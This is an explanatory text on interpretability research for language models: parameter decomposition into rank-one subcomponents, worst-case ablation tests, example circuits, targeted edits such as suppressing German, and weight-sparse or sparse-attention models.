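If the matrix is divided into single weights, every input needs both parts, so no mask can show that the matrix handles singular and plural subjects separately. Dividing it into A and B does show this, because singular subjects need only A and plural subjects need only B. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, so finding the more informative division requires looking at the inputs.

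A large matrix can spread a simple computation across all its weights. Suppose a 768-by-768 matrix reads one direction and writes another, and both directions are spread evenly over all the coordinates. Two lists of 768 numbers describe the whole matrix, but its 589,824 weights all have the same magnitude, so a mask that keeps 0.01% of them passes on only 0.01% of the signal.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a single weight has a simple explanation. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs to pick out such tokens. They then restored the weight only where a program fired. A program passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere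 else recovered at most 25%. It also had to fire on no more than half of all tokens and keep working on ten fresh samples of text.

Only 0.4% of the sampled weights in Pythia-70M passed, and 1.5% in a small model trained on children's stories. These rates are probably too low, because the programs mostly checked a token and its neighbours and would miss a weight whose role depends on meaning. The researchers also point out that even when a weight passes, its explanation describes only when the weight matters, not what it computes.

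### Parts that a model can do without

Parameter decomposition looks for parts like A and B in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that reads the direction v and writes the direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows, since one matrix may implement more functions than it has dimensions. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and a penalty keeps it small.

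Infinitely many sums give the same W, so the training has to favour informative ones. A second neural network reads the original model's activations and predicts, for every subcomponent at every token, an importance g between 0 and 1. The subcomponent is then multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays in full. If g is 0, it can be absent, present or anywhere in between. The training pushes g down as far as it can while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones, whatever the values of r. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that matter on many tokens, so that unrelated functions don't end up in one part.

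*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, chose r at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search by gradient ascent for the values of r that do the most damage. This search matters when parts cancel out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes them together could wrongly count both as unneeded. Removing either alone shifts the logit by 5, so the stricter test counts both as needed.

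The stricter test also rules out a trivial solution. A decomposition could consist of invented sets of weights, one for each training text, where each set produces the right output for its own text and counts as unneeded on all others. This would reproduce the model perfectly when the unneeded sets are removed, but it would explain nothing. It would fail the stricter test because leaving in random or worst-case amounts of the unneeded sets would turn the output into nonsense.

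### How much the parts recover

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They split all 24 of its matrices other than the embeddings into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 were needed for each token. In further runs with half to four times as many subcomponents available, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is encouraging because methods that split activations into parts tend to find more parts when more are available.

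The table gives the model's average loss in predicting the next token when only some of the parts are in place. The last column shows what share of its total training computation the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| What is in place | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
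| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss rises only slightly, but the last column falls steeply because the loss improves slowly late in training. With only the 2% of subcomponents in use at a typical token, the model is about as good as the original was an eighth of the way through training. That is good performance for so few parts, though the supposedly unneeded ones clearly contribute something.

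The gap is larger under worst-case removal. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging values of r, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing every token with equal probability would give at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the model was already confidently wrong. Removing some combinations of parts marked as unneeded can therefore ruin the model's predictions.

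Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack, because a long enough search can add up tiny side effects from circuits that play no real part on a given input. They expect better robustness to be possible but don't know how much is enough. Researchers need robustness to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, because those explanations can't simply be added together if a part irrelevant to one input can still disturb the model's computation on it.

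### One behaviour across several heads

Most circuit studies treat an attention head as a unit, but the subcomponents of the query and key matrices had weights in several heads. This alone is weak evidence that a computation spans heads, since the method doesn't confine a subcomponent to one head. An experiment on the model's second attention layer gives stronger evidence. One head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most of the others also attend to recent tokens to some degree. When the researchers removed one particular query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

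The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which matters mostly on punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and". Together they make several heads attend to the last boundary in the text. So one head does at least two jobs, and each job is spread over several heads. A list of heads, whether it comes from a weight mask or from activation patching, can't separate these jobs.

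Another query subcomponent shows why importance has to depend on the input. It responds strongly to nearly all forms of "to be", but usually matters to the output only when there is an earlier "it", "there" or "here" to attend to, as in "there is". A mask fitted to a whole dataset would keep or drop this subcomponent on every input.

### Why "her" follows "The princess lost"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for the subcomponents needed for this one prediction, again testing them against worst-case removal of the others. The search left 150 subcomponents, and the strongest influences on "her" formed two pathways.

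One pathway carries the information that the princess is female:

1. Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess" and write to the residual stream.
2. At the same word, a value subcomponent in the last attention layer reads what they wrote.
3. An output subcomponent in that layer adds the result at "lost", which raises the score of "her".

The query and key subcomponents that connect the two words are active on almost every token, so the model attends to "princess" because it is the previous word, not because it is a female noun. Removing the output subcomponent from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

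The other pathway starts from "lost". Subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to verbs and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow them. For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess circuit. The two circuits shared most of the verb pathway, but the prince circuit lacked the pathway for femaleness.

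The researchers then repeated the search for "her" without testing other combinations. This search returned only six subcomponents, almost exactly those on the two pathways. Together they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's 0.586, and the same six also worked on "The lady lost her crown". But under worst-case removal the probability fell below 0.0005.

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they don't explain well how the model reaches it. None is a query or key subcomponent, so when everything else is removed, the last attention layer attends equally to all the words so far. The circuit also omits whatever suppresses competing predictions, which may be why it outperforms the full model.

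Even the larger circuit is incomplete. It gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under worst-case removal, and the researchers interpreted only its strongest pathways. They used gradients to measure the links between parts. Gradients estimate how strongly one part affects another on this sentence, but not the rule that connects them.

### Changing one number to suppress German

If subcomponents have real functions, changing one should change the matching behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by editing a subcomponent that matters when the model processes the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects than the manual edit. A LoRA trained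 on ten examples did more damage than the manual edit on ordinary text, but less on the words around the emoticon. The researchers chose this task because the model had several subcomponents devoted to it.

A researcher at Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, later used the same decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German text. The researcher first took the 16 subcomponents most closely linked to German and trained only a multiplier for each. A language model had earlier labeled most of the 16 as concerning foreign languages in general, and just one, in the value matrix of the last layer, as concerning German alone. Training that subcomponent's multiplier alone worked better than training all 16.

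The aim was to raise the loss on German to 10.83, the loss from giving every token the same probability, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. The single multiplier did this with about four tokens of German training text. Rank-1 and rank-4 LoRAs, with roughly 55,000 and 221,000 trained parameters, needed 32 tokens. A LoRA restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent fell in between, so knowing the right matrix explains only part of the multiplier's advantage.

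The side effects also differed. The training objective was mistakenly set up to preserve only English. The LoRAs usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well, while the single multiplier damaged Italian but left French and Spanish almost untouched. The texts on which the subcomponent was active suggested that it wasn't purely German and that its label was incomplete.

The four-token figure doesn't include the large amount of text, some of it German, already used for the decomposition and the labels. A LoRA needs neither the decomposition nor the labels. The model was also small and initially not very good at German.

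The result does show that the subcomponent is specific enough for a change to it to spare two related languages that the training was not set up to protect. It does not show that the model stored its German in that one subcomponent. In the runs that worked best, the multiplier became negative, so the subcomponent pushed the predictions in the opposite direction from before. As with the optimized edits at random attention heads, a part can be a good place to control an ability that much of the model supports.

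The decomposition takes a lot of compute. The network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the 67-million-weight model being decomposed. Earlier versions of the method had been applied only to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small, so decomposing a model of this size is a large advance, but the model is still about a hundredth the size of the 7-billion-weight models in many of the fine-tuning studies.

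Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future work apply the method only to the weight change from fine-tuning. A newly learned skill could then be described as a list of directions, along with the texts on which each one matters, instead of a list of grafted weights.

### Training models with few weights

A model with few enough nonzero weights might not need to be decomposed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

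In such a model an edge is a non-zero weight, so a weight mask and a circuit can be the same object. The researchers defined nodes finely, as single neurons, attention channels, or reads from and writes to one coordinate. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask over the nodes and fixed every node outside the mask at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on their training text. Removing the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

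One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
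3. The head copies the other neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

The circuit's neurons and attention channels have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find the circuit from the weights alone.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure on inputs that the search had not used. But the circuit's main channels have 283 edges, and tracing it without examples of the task would be hard.

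Single weights are easier to explain in these models too. In the test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on children's stories. One weight mattered only on the words "import" and "from". Among nine weights feeding a neuron that responds to numbers, some were specific to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. Most of the non-zero weights still had no robust explanation.

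Sparse weights do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small story-writing models and found smaller circuits in most comparisons. Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods" was "is", and the correct next word after the same sentence about a girl was "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

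Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits picked the pronoun that didn't match the second name. They failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly, as must happen in the six-part "her" circuit.

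These faults come from the pruning, not the sparse models. Drori replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Testing circuits against worst-case removal, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, would probably expose the false ones.

The main obstacle to weight-sparse models is the computation they require. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones.

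An alternative approach was to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between them. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translating that change into the dense model's activations made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

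### Sparse attention in existing models

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made only the attention sparse, which let them start from existing models. Normally, every token gives at least a little attention to every earlier one. They added a gate, either open or closed, to each of these links, with the probability of opening set by the query and key. Further training then closed as many gates as possible while holding the model's loss near a target just above its original value.

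GPT-2, with 124 million weights, kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 was trained on texts of 64 tokens, so a head used on average at most about nine links per text.

The circuits also shrank, although the training did not optimize for smaller circuits. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks in both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Tracing how attention connects the parts of a GPT-2 circuit took minutes instead of hours.

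Researchers have applied the method to models about a hundred times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but it makes less of the model readable. Because the weights remain dense, it shows which tokens and heads exchange information but not what any weight matrix does with that information. The further training also changed the weights, so a circuit found in the sparse model is direct evidence only about that model. Using it to explain the original would require comparing the model before and after training, as with any other fine-tuning.
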